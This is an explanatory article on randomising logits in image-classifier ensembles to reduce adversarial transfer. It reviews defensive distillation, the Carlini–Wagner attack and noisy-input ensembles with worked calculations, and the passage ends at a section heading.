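# Randomising logits in classifier ensembles to reduce adversarial transfer, and the cost in clean accuracy

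## Ensembles, logits and attacks that transfer

Logit randomisation is a proposed defence for image classifiers, particularly ensembles, in which several neural networks classify the same picture and a simple rule combines their answers. The defence makes each network's raw class scores, called logits, partly random, in the hope that a picture altered to fool one network will be less likely to fool the others. The randomness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and an attacker who knows about it may find a way around it. The idea grew out of an episode in 2015 and 2016, when a different defence seemed to work extremely well for some months and then turned out to give almost no protection.

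### From a picture to a label

A small network might classify pictures of handwritten digits as 7, 1 or 9. It receives each picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. For a picture of a 7, the logits might be 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 1 for "9". Logits can take any value, including negative ones.

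A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves the order of the classes.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 5 | At T = 100 |
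|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.844 | 0.451 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.114 | 0.302 | 0.332 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.247 | 0.329 |

A higher temperature moves the probabilities towards an even split, though "7" remains the most likely class. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 4 − 2 = 2. It is positive only when the network is right.

### Three kinds of attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues first described such examples in 2013. A faint change to many pixels of the handwritten 7 might move the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1.0. The margin would then be −0.2 and the network would label the image "1", though a person would still see a 7. The attack is targeted if the attacker chose "1" in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label would do.

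How an attacker finds such a change depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel got slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then shifts every pixel in the harmful direction.

An attacker who lacks the weights of the whole system can craft an adversarial example on a single network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one network to fool another. That network may be one member of an ensemble or a surrogate, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the target. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains a surrogate, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the target.

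The query attacker cannot see any weights and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some query attacks search directly for a harmful change to an input through repeated queries, while others use the outputs to build a surrogate. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, built surrogates for image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent 800 queries to each classifier, trained a simple surrogate on the returned labels, and used the surrogate to craft adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of those examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

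### Transfer and the vote

The strength of transfer between ordinary networks matters for ensembles because their members usually resemble each other. Papernot and colleagues measured it on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained five networks of the same design on separate sets of 10,000 images, with no images in common, then made 10,000 adversarial examples on each network from test images that none of the networks had seen. For every pair of networks, at least 49% of the examples made on one also fooled the other. The changes to the images were large, up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so this figure may not hold for other attacks.

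Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offered a geometric explanation of transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Around a given image, the changes that fool a model form a connected region with roughly 25 independent directions, and two models trained for the same task share a significant part of that region. They also constructed cases where attacks do not transfer, and concluded that a defence against transferred attacks might be possible even for models that fall to a direct white-box attack. Ensemble defences try to exploit roughly this possibility.

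An ensemble can combine its members' predictions by majority vote or by averaging. A majority vote picks the class that most members predict. Averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities (or of their logits) and picks the class with the highest mean. The two rules can disagree because a vote counts every member equally, while in an average one confident member can outweigh several less confident ones. Suppose that, for an image of a 7, two members give "7" a probability of 0.55 and "1" a probability of 0.45, while a third, which has been fooled, gives "7" only 0.05 and "1" 0.95. The vote is two to one for "7", but the average is 0.38 for "7" and 0.62 for "1", so the averaged ensemble is wrong.

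People built ensembles for accuracy long before they used them for defence. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained ten copies of a speech-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. Averaging their predictions raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9% to 61.1%, so different starting weights alone made the networks' errors different enough for averaging to help.

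Classifiers that make different errors on ordinary inputs may still make the same errors on adversarial ones, and then a vote gives little protection. An attack on a voting ensemble has to fool several members with one change. Kariyappa and Qureshi note that this change must lie where the members' vulnerable regions overlap, so a larger overlap makes the attack easier. Papernot and colleagues tested a vote among five types of MNIST classifier: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. The ensemble misclassified 44.14% of the examples crafted on the logistic regression alone. The neural network misclassified at most 38.27% of the examples crafted on any of the five types, so in the worst case the vote did worse than its best member.

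The ensemble could have done even worse, because the same logistic-regression examples fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%, and those two models and the logistic regression hold three of the five votes. The ensemble probably withstood as many examples as it did because the fooled members did not always predict the same wrong digit. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports a 2017 result from Liu and colleagues that gives this explanation some support. They found that untargeted examples transfer easily, while targeted ones rarely make another model predict the chosen wrong label.

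### Defensive distillation

Logit randomisation grew out of distillation, which Hinton and colleagues developed to compress a large network or an ensemble into one small network. They noticed that the large model's tiny probabilities hold useful information. The model might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. At a temperature of T = 1, such numbers are too close to zero to influence training. So they raised the temperature to spread the probabilities more evenly across the classes, and trained the small network to match them at that same temperature. On MNIST, this cut a small network's test errors from 146 to 74, against 67 for the large one.

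Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation as a defence. They trained a network at a high temperature, recorded its soft probabilities for every training image, and trained a second network of the same size on those probabilities at the same temperature. The second network ran at a temperature of 1 in use. They attacked it with a white-box method that changes a few pixels by a large amount, trying to make it misclassify each of 100 test images as each of the nine wrong classes. At a training temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

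The defence lowered clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that a classifier gets right, very little. At a temperature of 20, clean accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on the full MNIST test set and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. No temperature tested lowered it by more than 1.37 percentage points.

Their explanation was that distillation smooths the network. With the logits fixed, raising the temperature shrinks every gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and they thought training stored this lower sensitivity in the weights. After distillation at a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation.

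But the logits do not stay fixed. The first evidence of a problem came in July 2016, in Carlini and Wagner's short paper *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by scaling the softmax inputs back down before computing gradients and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

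*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a longer paper from the next month, explained why such a small repair was enough. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, and the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. The paper measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. In the example of the handwritten 7, the logits 4, 2 and 1 would become 400, 200 and 100. Once the temperature goes back to 1, the probability of "1" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it cannot find the adversarial examples that still exist. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) therefore counts defensive distillation as gradient masking.

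### The attack on the logits

Carlini and Wagner then built an attack that ignores the softmax altogether. It looks for a change δ to the picture x that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

and x + δ must remain a valid image. The first term keeps the change small. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i on the altered picture, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and c is a constant that sets how much fooling the network counts against keeping the change small. A search picks roughly the smallest c that works.

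The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far past the decision boundary the example must go, measured in logits. For the handwritten 7 with "1" as the target, the difference inside f starts at 4 − 2 = 2. On the altered picture, with logits 2.9, 3.1 and 1.0, it is −0.2. If κ = 0, f cannot fall below zero, so once the target class draws level, raising its logit further does not reduce f, and the search works on making δ smaller. If κ = 5, f keeps falling until the logit of "1" leads by 5. An example made with κ = 0 sits almost on the boundary, so a slightly different network can still give it the right label.

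Using the logits had another advantage besides getting round distillation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the best was a difference of logits. It produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, the probability-based loss that earlier attacks had favoured. When they moved in a straight line from a clean picture to an adversarial one, the target's logit rose almost linearly, while the target's probability hardly moved at first and then rose sharply. An attack that follows the probability therefore has very little to guide it at the start, even on an undefended network.

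Carlini and Wagner's new attack succeeded every time against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under all three distance measures they tried. Distillation somewhat increased the average change the attack made to an image, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 (in Euclidean distance, for a randomly chosen target). Carlini and Wagner call this benefit marginal, which seems fair for MNIST and slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, though the attack's perfect success rate supports their view. They also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and found no relation between temperature and distance.

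They reported that the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack, kept failing on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later claimed that a targeted attack of the gradient-sign type also defeats distillation.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence through transfer, using κ to raise the confidence of their adversarial examples. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made examples on one and tried them on the other. The success rate climbed steadily as κ rose from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, it took κ = 40 to reach 100%, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't stop it. They argued that a defence has to break transfer, because otherwise an attacker can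 make examples on a network that is easy to attack and use them against the harder one. They therefore asked designers of new defences to test against high-confidence examples.

### Making the logits random

Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, drew a different lesson from the history of distillation. They reasoned that because the strongest attack needs the logits, a defender can randomise them to make the attacker's search unreliable. Unlike Carlini and Wagner, they attribute distillation's early success to a mismatch between the network's temperature and the one the attacks assumed, but their case for random logits does not depend on which explanation is right. Distillation is still a worrying precedent, because it also worked by disrupting the attacker's search, and an attacker who can sample the random logits many times may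 be able to average out the noise.

A designer can randomise the logits by adding noise either to the logits themselves, which is direct logit noise, or to the image just before it enters the network. Liang and Samavi added noise to the image, using an ensemble of fifty networks, and called the results "noisy logits".

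## Noise added directly to each member's logits

The simplest way to randomise logits is to add noise to them directly, leaving the input image unchanged. Each member computes its logits as usual, then adds an independent random number to each one, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The ensemble votes on the noisy logits or averages them. Liang and Samavi rejected this design because an attacker could recover the true logits by averaging repeated answers. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) avoided it in their own ensemble, *CEAR*, for the same reason.

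Direct logit noise has other problems even if the attacker never sends a query. Most of them follow from a few lines of algebra. No published experiment seems to test exactly this design in an ensemble, so the numerical examples here are original calculations unless a source is named.

### How often the noise changes an answer

Suppose that only two classes matter and that the correct one leads by a margin m. The noise on the margin is the difference between two independent draws, which has a standard deviation of s√2. The answer flips when that difference outweighs the margin, so

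P(flip) = Φ(−m / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The handwritten 7 has a margin of 2, so with s = 1 the member answers "1" about 7.9% of the time. The third class, "9", has a logit of 1 and adds a little to this, but the total error cannot exceed 9.6%.

With nine such members, a majority vote fails only if at least five flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Averaging the logits instead lowers the chance of a flip to about 0.001%, because the average of nine independent draws has a third of the standard deviation of one. The table gives the flip probability for other margins, assuming all nine members have the same margin.

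| Margin ÷ s | One member | Vote of nine | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 36% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| 1 | 24% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.23% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The noise therefore lowers clean accuracy mostly on pictures where the network's margin was already small. If 90% of test pictures had a margin of 4s and the other 10% a margin of 0.5s, a single noisy member would lose about 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, and a vote of nine would lose about 1.9.

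Results from single networks are consistent with this. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, added normal noise to the softmax probabilities of three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). Accuracy hardly fell for standard deviations up to 0.02. The flip formula explains why, with the gap between the top two probabilities in place of the margin. At a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise flips about one in 5,000 answers when the gap is 0.1 and 24% of them when the gap is 0.02, but few ordinary pictures produce a gap that small.

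Noisy logits are also closely related to the softmax. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) uses a result from econometrics about Gumbel noise, which has a lopsided bell-shaped distribution. If one adds an independent standard Gumbel draw to every logit, the chance that a class has the highest logit equals its softmax probability before the noise. A member with this noise would call the handwritten 7 a "7" 84.4% of the time. Normal noise gives slightly different numbers, but the member still picks each class at random with roughly its softmax probability.

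### What happens to a transferred example

An adversarial example that transfers to a member makes that member's margin negative. The probability that noise makes it positive again is also Φ(−m / (s√2)), where m is now the size of the negative margin. This is always less than one half. It is an overestimate when there are more than two classes, because the noise may also raise a third class, which is also wrong, to the top.

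The altered 7 from earlier, with a margin of −0.2, would get the right label about 44% of the time if s = 1. This rate is high because the attack stopped just past the decision boundary. A higher-confidence adversarial example that left the member with a margin of −5 would get the right label only 0.02% of the time. Raising s to 10 would lift that figure to 36%, but the same noise would make the member misclassify the clean 7 about 44% of the time.

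Combining the members makes this worse. If an attack leaves all nine with a margin of −1, one noisy member is still correct 24% of the time, but the vote is correct only 4.1% of the time and the average only 1.7%. The same table entries gave the harm on clean pictures. Voting protected clean accuracy by cancelling the noise, which it does equally well on attacked pictures.

There is an exception when the attack fools only some members. If it leaves five members with a margin of −1 and four with a margin of +2, the vote without noise is always five to four for the wrong class. With s = 1 the vote is right about 63% of the time, because noise changes the answers of the five fooled members more often than those of the four correct ones. Noise can therefore help here, by making the vote depend on the size of each member's margin. Averaging the logits already does this. The mean margin is (4 ×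 2 − 5 × 1) / 9, or about +0.33, so an averaging ensemble is always right on this image without noise, but only 76% of the time with it. If the signs are reversed, so that five members are narrowly right and four are badly fooled, the vote is always right without noise and wrong 63% of the time with it.

In their experiments at high noise levels, Aithal and Li protected accuracy by restoring the original top class whenever the noise displaced it, except in tests against attackers who see only labels. With this correction, the noise does not reduce clean accuracy, but it also cannot stop a transferred example, because the network gives every picture the label it would have given without noise. This is not a flaw in their method, which they aimed at attackers who rely on queries, but a defence against transfer has to change some labels.

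### Lower correlation, same weakness

Voting protects an ensemble against attacks more when its members fail on different images. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies this effect in ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that fit the data about equally well. The paper counts how many members an attack fools on a single input and proves bounds for a majority vote, both when members fail independently and when their failures are correlated.

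Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and direct logit noise lowers the correlation between members only by increasing the variance. The covariance between members stays the same, so the lower correlation alone does not show that a defender has gained anything.

Suppose that across a set of attacked pictures each member's margin has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and that the covariance between any two members is 0.8, so the members tend to do badly on the same pictures. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each margin, which requires s ≈ 0.71 on each logit, doubles each member's variance to 2. The covariance stays at 0.8 because one member's noise is unrelated to another's, so the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

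If V is a member's variance and C the covariance between two members, the average margin of k members has a variance of

C + (V − C) / k

The noise increases V without changing C. A larger ensemble shrinks only the second term. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the error rates are as follows.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between members | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Error of one member | 15.9% | 24.0% |
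| Error of the average of nine | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| Error of the average of very many | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Adding noise to each member's logits halves the correlation between members, but the ensemble of nine does slightly worse. Adding more members brings the error back down to 13.2%, the same floor as without noise. This floor comes from images on which the members share a weakness.

If an adversarial example leaves a second member with a margin of −0.2, noise with s = 1 cuts the measured transfer from 100% to about 56%, even though the example lies just as far inside that member's vulnerable region as before. A table of pairwise transfer rates would therefore show a large improvement, but only part of it would carry over to the ensemble's vote.

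Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, derived the same pattern for ensembles whose input is noisy. They worked on randomised smoothing, a method that adds normal noise to a picture many times and reports the class that the network predicts most often across the noisy copies. They split each member's logits into a part that depends on the clean picture and on how training went, and a part that comes from the noise. For each part, the variance of the ensemble's margin relative to that of a single network is

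(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly that part is correlated across members. If ζ = 0 the ratio is 1/k and goes to zero as the ensemble grows. Otherwise it approaches ζ. With direct logit noise, ζ is zero for the noise by design, so the noise disappears in a large ensemble, while the errors that members share keep their own ζ.

Horváth and colleagues checked their model on 50 small networks that differed only in their random training seed, using 100 pictures and 1,000 noise draws for each network. The model matched the observed logits very closely at an input noise of 0.25 and fairly well at 1.0. They also measured the gain from averaging networks on CIFAR-10, using every twentieth test picture and an input noise of 0.5. With ordinary noise training, averaging ten larger networks raised accuracy from 65.8% to 69.0% and the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648.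 The certified radius is the size of change to the picture within which the answer provably stays the same. For members trained on adversarial examples, the average radius rose only from 0.707 to 0.730, and accuracy fell from 52.6% to 52.4%.

These gains come from cancelling noise that randomised smoothing needs for its robustness proof. The method adds noise to the image because the attacker also changes the image, and the proof compares the two. Noise on the logits allows such a proof only if the defender already knows how far an attack can move the logits.

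### The attacker's gradient

Noise might still help if it spoiled the search for adversarial examples, but against an attacker who knows the weights it hardly does. Write the noisy logit as z̃ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the random number. It does not depend on the picture x, so it vanishes when the attacker differentiates with respect to pixel j:

∂z̃ᵢ / ∂xⱼ = ∂zᵢ / ∂xⱼ

The Carlini–Wagner attack follows the gradient of the difference between two logits, so it gets the true direction even when noise is added to them. The noise can only affect which competing class, right or wrong, appears to have the highest logit, and whether the attack's confidence target κ appears to have been met.

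The noise affects attacks that follow the cross-entropy loss a little more, because their gradient is a sum of the logit gradients weighted according to the noisy probabilities. But an attacker who has the network's weights can run it without adding the noise, craft an example on the noise-free members, and choose κ large enough for the example to survive the noise. A margin of −3.3s keeps the chance of a correct answer below 1%. For s = 1, the required κ is about 3.3, well within the range that Carlini and Wagner used for transfer.

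Aithal and Li seem to have regarded this as common knowledge. They noted that earlier work had added noise to the input or inside the network but had hardly studied noise on the output. They suggested this was because those defences originated in the white-box setting, where output noise doesn't help.

A defender could let the size of the noise depend on the image, so that z̃ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + σᵢ(x)εᵢ. The gradient then has an extra random term, εᵢ ∂σᵢ/∂xⱼ. This term has mean zero, so an attacker can average it out over many draws, or leave it out from the start if they have the weights.

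### Trained noise before the last layer

The strongest case for noise near the output comes from a single network rather than an ensemble. In *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020) added normally distributed noise to the features that enter the last linear layer. That layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix, so the logits receive correlated mixtures of the noise. Training uses only clean images and adjusts the shape of the noise along with the weights.

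They proved a bound for the case of two classes. Let G be the increase in the chance of a wrong answer when the worst permitted attack replaces the clean picture. Then

G ≤ Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw)

Here Δ is a limit on how far the attack can move the noise-free score, w is the last layer's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The noise that reaches the score has variance wᵀΣw, so more of it means a smaller bound.

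G is the gap between the error rates on clean and attacked pictures, so it can shrink because the clean error rises. Suppose a picture has a margin of 2 and an attack lowers it to −1. Without noise, the classifier is always right on the clean picture and always wrong on the attacked one. If the noise on the margin has a standard deviation of √2, the error rates are 7.9% and 76%, a gap of 68 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 10, they are 42% and 54%, which narrows the gap to 12 points but leaves the classifier close to useless.

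Eustratiadis and colleagues trained their network with a loss that combines the usual classification loss on clean images with a reward for increasing the logarithm of wᵀΣw. The network therefore has to stay accurate as the noise grows, which requires larger margins. They attacked it with gradients averaged over 50 draws of the noise, having found that the results stopped changing at around 40. They report better robustness than earlier noisy networks across several image datasets.

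This fits with the argument about gradients. Their noise does not depend on the image either, so the derivative of the logits is the same with and without it. If the network resists an attacker who averages over the noise, that resistance probably comes mostly from the trained weights rather than the noise added at the end. This suggests using direct logit noise during training and perhaps removing it afterwards.

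### Noise during training

When a member trains with noise on its logits, it minimises the cross-entropy loss averaged over the noise. For small s one can expand the loss around the noise-free logits. The first-order term averages to zero, because the noise has a mean of zero. The second-order term is half the variance times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, and for cross-entropy those are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of class i. The probabilities add up to 1, so training with noise is roughly the same as training without it and adding the penalty

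(s² / 2) · (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the general form of this penalty for noise in every layer except the last. Applying their formula to the logits gives the expression above. In their tests, the second-order penalty was larger than the remaining terms at the start of training and through the first hundred steps. Networks trained with the explicit penalty also followed almost the same course as networks trained with real noise.

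The penalty does not depend on the correct label, and it is lower for confident predictions, whether right or wrong. With s = 1, it is 0.136 for the handwritten 7, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and 0.333 for an even split between the three classes. For a member that gives 98% to the wrong class and splits the rest, the penalty is only 0.02, although the cross-entropy loss would be high. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) found the same tendency in logistic regression, where noise on the input features pushes probabilities away from one half.

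Camuto and colleagues conclude that noise in the hidden layers produces larger classification margins. When the noise is added to the logits, a network can enlarge its margins just by scaling up the logits. Multiplying them all by ten turns the margin of 2 into 20 and makes noise with s = 1 irrelevant, but changes neither the labels nor the adversarial examples. Distilled networks inflated their logits in much the same way. Eustratiadis and colleagues faced a related problem, since their network could have increased wᵀΣw just by inflating the weights, so they penalised large weights.

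Published tests of training with logit noise mostly measure clean accuracy. The most relevant is *Noisy Softmax* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2017), which subtracts a random non-negative amount from the correct class's logit and leaves the others unchanged. The amount shrinks as the network gets better at recognising the image. Chen, Deng and Du worried that training images stop contributing to learning once the network is nearly certain about them, and the noise is meant to delay that point.

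On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, subtracting one-sided noise from the correct class's logit during training lowered the test error from 31.77% to 28.48% at the best strength, but the error rose to 35.23% at the highest strength tested. A version with ordinary zero-mean noise behaved much like plain softmax. Expanding the loss suggests why. Subtracting n from the correct logit raises the loss by about n(1 − p), where p is the correct class's probability. One-sided noise has a positive average, so this first-order effect pushes the network to give the correct class a larger lead. With zero-mean noise the effect cancels, and only a weaker second-order penalty remains. The gain therefore came from the noise's positive average, which the plain proposal lacks.

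Collier and colleagues added zero-mean normal noise to the logits, with a size that the network predicts for each picture, to cope with training labels that are sometimes wrong. After deliberately corrupting labels in CIFAR-10, they reached 85.9% accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures, a small but statistically significant improvement over a standard softmax. They had to tune the softmax temperature to reach that accuracy, and the same kind of noise at a temperature of 1 gave 85.3%.

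*Deep Model Compression* (2016) adds noise during distillation to the logits of a large teacher network, for a random share of the training images, and trains a small student to match the noisy logits. The paper argues that this is equivalent to adding a regularisation term to the student's loss. But if the noise has a mean of zero and the loss is a squared difference, the student cannot affect the term's average value, so any benefit must come from the randomness of individual training steps.

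More importantly for an ensemble, noise in training does not directly encourage the members to have different vulnerabilities. If each member trains alone, its penalty depends only on its own probabilities. Independent noise draws send the members along slightly different paths, as different random seeds would, but the penalty does not increase if they end up with the same vulnerable regions. Training the members together on their averaged logits changes little. The noise on the average has a variance of s²/k, and the penalty becomes (s² / 2k) · (1 − Σᵢ p̄ᵢ²), where p̄ᵢ is the probability of class i computed from the averaged logits. This penalty depends only on the average, so two members that both give the handwritten 7 a margin of 2 incur the same penalty as two members with margins of 0 and 4 whose logits have the same average.

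## Fifty networks with noisy inputs and a majority vote

Liang and Samavi add fresh random noise to the image each time someone submits it, and their fifty networks then classify it by majority vote. They intended the vote to recover the accuracy lost to the noise.

Liang and Samavi posted a first version of their paper in 2020 and a heavily revised one in January 2021, which contains most of the results discussed here. The journal version, *Advanced defensive distillation with ensemble voting and noisy logits* (Liang and Samavi, 2023), presents the method as a fix for defensive distillation and contrasts it with training on adversarial examples. Samavi's group has kept using the idea, and Sadig and colleagues still used noisy logits in 2026.

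### Why the noise goes on the picture

Liang and Samavi rejected adding noise directly to the logits because an attacker can average it out over repeated queries. With s = 1, an attacker who submits the handwritten 7 a hundred times can estimate each logit to within about 0.1.

They also noticed that a defender has to protect more than the logits. If the network output noisy logits but clean probabilities, an attacker could invert the softmax to recover the clean logits, up to a constant added to all of them. An attacker who could read a clean earlier layer could compute the logits from it. Noise added to the input image passes through the whole network, so every layer's output is noisy.

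For small noise, the effect on the logits is roughly linear:

z(x + η) ≈ z(x) + J(x)η

Here η is the noise on the image x, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel. If the noise on each pixel has standard deviation σ, the noise on the margin has standard deviation of about σ‖∇m(x)‖, where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin.

The noise on the margin therefore grows with the network's sensitivity. Scaling up the logits reduces the effect of noise added directly to them, but not the effect of input noise, because multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies their derivatives by ten. This difference matters here because the ensemble's members train at very different temperatures and probably have logits of very different sizes. Direct noise large enough to disturb a member trained at a temperature of 500 would overwhelm the logits of one trained at 10.

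Unlike noise added directly to the logits, input noise also changes the attacker's gradient. The attacker gets the gradient at x + η, a random point near the picture, and this gradient may point in a somewhat different direction each time. Input noise therefore has a real chance of disrupting the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Averaging over input noise

An attacker can also average over input noise, but the average converges to the mean logits over all noisy copies of the picture, not the logits of the clean picture. Suppose a margin is 2 on the clean picture and falls by 1 for each unit of distance in either direction along some line. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along that line moves the picture by about 0.4 on average, so the attacker's average converges to a margin of about 1.6 rather than 2, however many queries they make.

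The attacker does not need the clean picture's margin of 2, however. The ensemble classifies only noisy copies of the picture, so their mean margin of 1.6 is a better guide to its behaviour. The error in the attacker's estimate of that mean shrinks as 1/√N after N queries, the same rate as with direct noise. An attacker who has the weights can average gradients over many noisy copies in the same way, a method called expectation over transformation. Input noise therefore prevents an attacker from recovering the exact logits, but this is weaker protection than it first appears.

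Liang and Samavi limit their claim about the noise to attackers who can query any layer but cannot build an exact copy of the network. They accept that an attacker with a copy would defeat the noise. For the vote, they instead assume that the attacker may know some members of the ensemble completely. These assumptions conflict when the two mechanisms are combined, because an attacker who knows a member completely can run it without noise.

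The experiments test an attacker somewhere in between. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients, which normally requires the weights, but in the noisy condition it runs on a network with the noise switched on. Each comparison therefore changes two things at once, because the noise is either off for both crafting the attack and running the ensemble, or on for both. The tables do not include an attack crafted without noise and used against the noisy ensemble, which is the obvious choice for an attacker with the weights.

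### The ensemble

All fifty networks share the small convolutional design that Carlini and Wagner used. Each was trained at a different temperature, from 10 to 500 in steps of 10. Liang and Samavi expected an attack made for one network to work less well on the others, because training at different temperatures would produce different weights. Carlini and Wagner had found that temperature didn't affect how much an attack had to change an image, but that doesn't settle whether attacks transfer between temperatures.

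For MNIST, each member trained on 1,100 images that no other member used. Liang and Samavi took this arrangement from PATE, a method for protecting private training data. In PATE, networks trained on separate parts of the data vote on the answer. On CIFAR-10, such small training sets gave poor accuracy, so all fifty members trained on the same 45,000 images. Individual members averaged 94.0% accuracy on MNIST and 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

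The revised version uses normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The first version used Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Liang and Samavi chose these levels by trial, trying to add enough noise without losing too much accuracy.

The two noise levels are far apart, even relative to the size of the attack that each dataset needs. If pixel values span a range of one, the MNIST noise moves a picture a Euclidean distance of about 14, compared with the 2.2 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on distilled networks. Nearly all of that movement is in harmless directions. Along the attack's direction, the noise typically moves the picture by 0.5, or 23% of the attack's distance. On CIFAR-10, it typically moves the picture by 0.03 along the attack's direction, or 5% of the attack's distance of 0.60. The noise therefore very likely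 has a larger effect on MNIST, whether helpful or harmful.

To explain why voting should restore accuracy, Liang and Samavi give a formula for the probability that the vote is right. It takes the probability that the largest group is entirely correct and sums it over every way of dividing the members into groups. These events overlap, so the sum is not a probability. For two independent members that are each right 90% of the time, it is 0.81 + 0.90 = 1.71. Voting should still restore accuracy, and their measurements support this.

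| Sample | Member, no noise | Member, noise | Ensemble, no noise | Ensemble, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15 images | – | – | 100% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, 30 images | 96.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 20 images | 95.5% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 images | – | – | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 images | 79.5% | 76.6% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images | 84.8% | 81.6% | 95.0% | 92.8% |

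On unattacked MNIST pictures, the noise lowered an average member's accuracy by almost seven percentage points but barely lowered the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, voting raised accuracy by more than ten points with or without noise, but the noise still lowered the ensemble's accuracy by two or three points.

The samples are tiny (an accuracy of 93.3% means 14 of 15 images), and each row uses the sample from a different attack. The CIFAR-10 samples also seem to have been easy, since members averaged 79.5% and 84.8% on them but 72.4% on the validation images. The table therefore gives a fair idea of how much the noise lowers accuracy on these images, but probably overstates how accurate the ensemble would be on a full test set.

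### Attacks on one member

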